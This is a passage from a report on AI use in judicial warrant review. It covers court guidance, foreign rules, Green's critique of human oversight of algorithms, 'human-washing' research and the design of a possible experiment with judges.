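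The researchers conclude that the extra output did not reduce quality. Appeals are a reasonable measure of quality in an ordinary trial court, where the losing side can challenge a decision. They would be a poor measure for secret warrants, because the targets rarely learn of them. The 6.3% increase in output is also small compared with any large rise in requests.

In July 2025, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew decisions that contained invented quotations and other errors. In letters that US Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, both judges said that someone on their staff had used an AI tool and that the drafts had skipped the usual review. Lawyers in the two cases had noticed the errors, but when a judge approves a surveillance request, no opposing lawyer reads the decision.

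On 31 July 2025 the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends that users independently verify its output. Legal Tech Monitor (2026) reports that in February 2026 an appeals court, quoting Grassley, wrote in a footnote that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* cites surveys suggesting that most federal judges nonetheless use AI in some way. Lawfare describes their options as avoiding the most advanced models, using personal accounts on consumer terms, or relying on tools built into legal research services.

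Other countries range from strict to permissive:

- Pakistan's Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that AI cannot replace a judge's decision, although about 1,500 judges already used JudgeGPT, according to 24 News HD's *Artificial intelligence can’t substitute judge’s decision-making*.
- The EU's AI Act classifies AI for the justice system as high-risk, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* notes.
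- Some Chinese courts use software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, as Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe.

Most of these rules, like IPCO's pledge to keep a human in the loop, specify who makes the decision but not what the judge must read or whether the judge should see the AI's view first.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2021) surveyed rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the rules ask of them. He argues that such rules can do more harm than good, because they make flawed systems look acceptable and let the agency and the company that sold the system avoid responsibility by leaving a person to blame for each mistake. In 2025 he pointed out that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

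Newer research supports the point about appearances. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 people to judge the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions, according to HKU Law's *Benjamin Chen et al on Mitigating the Judicial Human–AI Fairness Gap* (2026). People thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than a human judge's. Even minimal human review of the algorithm's recommendation closed the gap, though only partly among Black liberals. The researchers call the danger of such minimal review "human-washing". An agency has little reason to pay for careful review if a quick signature satisfies the public.

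Three findings weaken the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Experts doing familiar work show less automation bias than online workers. The students in Los Angeles caught most of the AI's mistakes when it quoted its evidence. Human judges working alone are not a reliable standard, and *Man and machine* (2026) cites research showing anchoring, confirmation bias and extreme differences between asylum judges who received cases at random. Green's criticism is strongest against rules that require a person to be present but don't specify how much time or information that person gets or how their performance is tested.

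A second lock also differs from the oversight Green criticises, because its judges reviewed officials' requests long before AI was involved. But his criticism would still apply if the judges could only skim the requests.

Green's solution is also prior approval. An agency would have to show that an algorithm belongs in the decision and that its human oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the plan democratically. This resembles O'Keefe's vote in Congress but adds a requirement for evidence. Tests with planted cases could provide that evidence, and an agency would need to repeat them as volume grew.

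### No experiment on warrant review

No published experiment appears to have tested AI help in the review of search or surveillance warrants. The default judgment study comes closest, but the requirements reviewers checked in it are mostly facts they can find in the file, such as a date or an address. Probable cause is a judgment about the combined weight of the facts, and judges disagree about the standard itself.

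A trial would take fairly little of reviewers' time. Suppose reviewers without AI catch 70% of bad affidavits and the researchers want to detect a rise to 85%. Each group would need to review about 120 bad affidavits to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one affidavit in ten were bad, each group would review 1,200 in total. Utah's 119 judges, split into two groups, could do this by reviewing about 20 affidavits each, which would take each judge about an hour at the current median of three minutes per affidavit.

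A panel of experienced lawyers with plenty of time would first have to agree on which affidavits lacked probable cause. The judges would also know that researchers were watching them and might read more carefully than usual. Hiding test cases in the judges' ordinary queue would avoid this, but the state's courts would have to agree to it.
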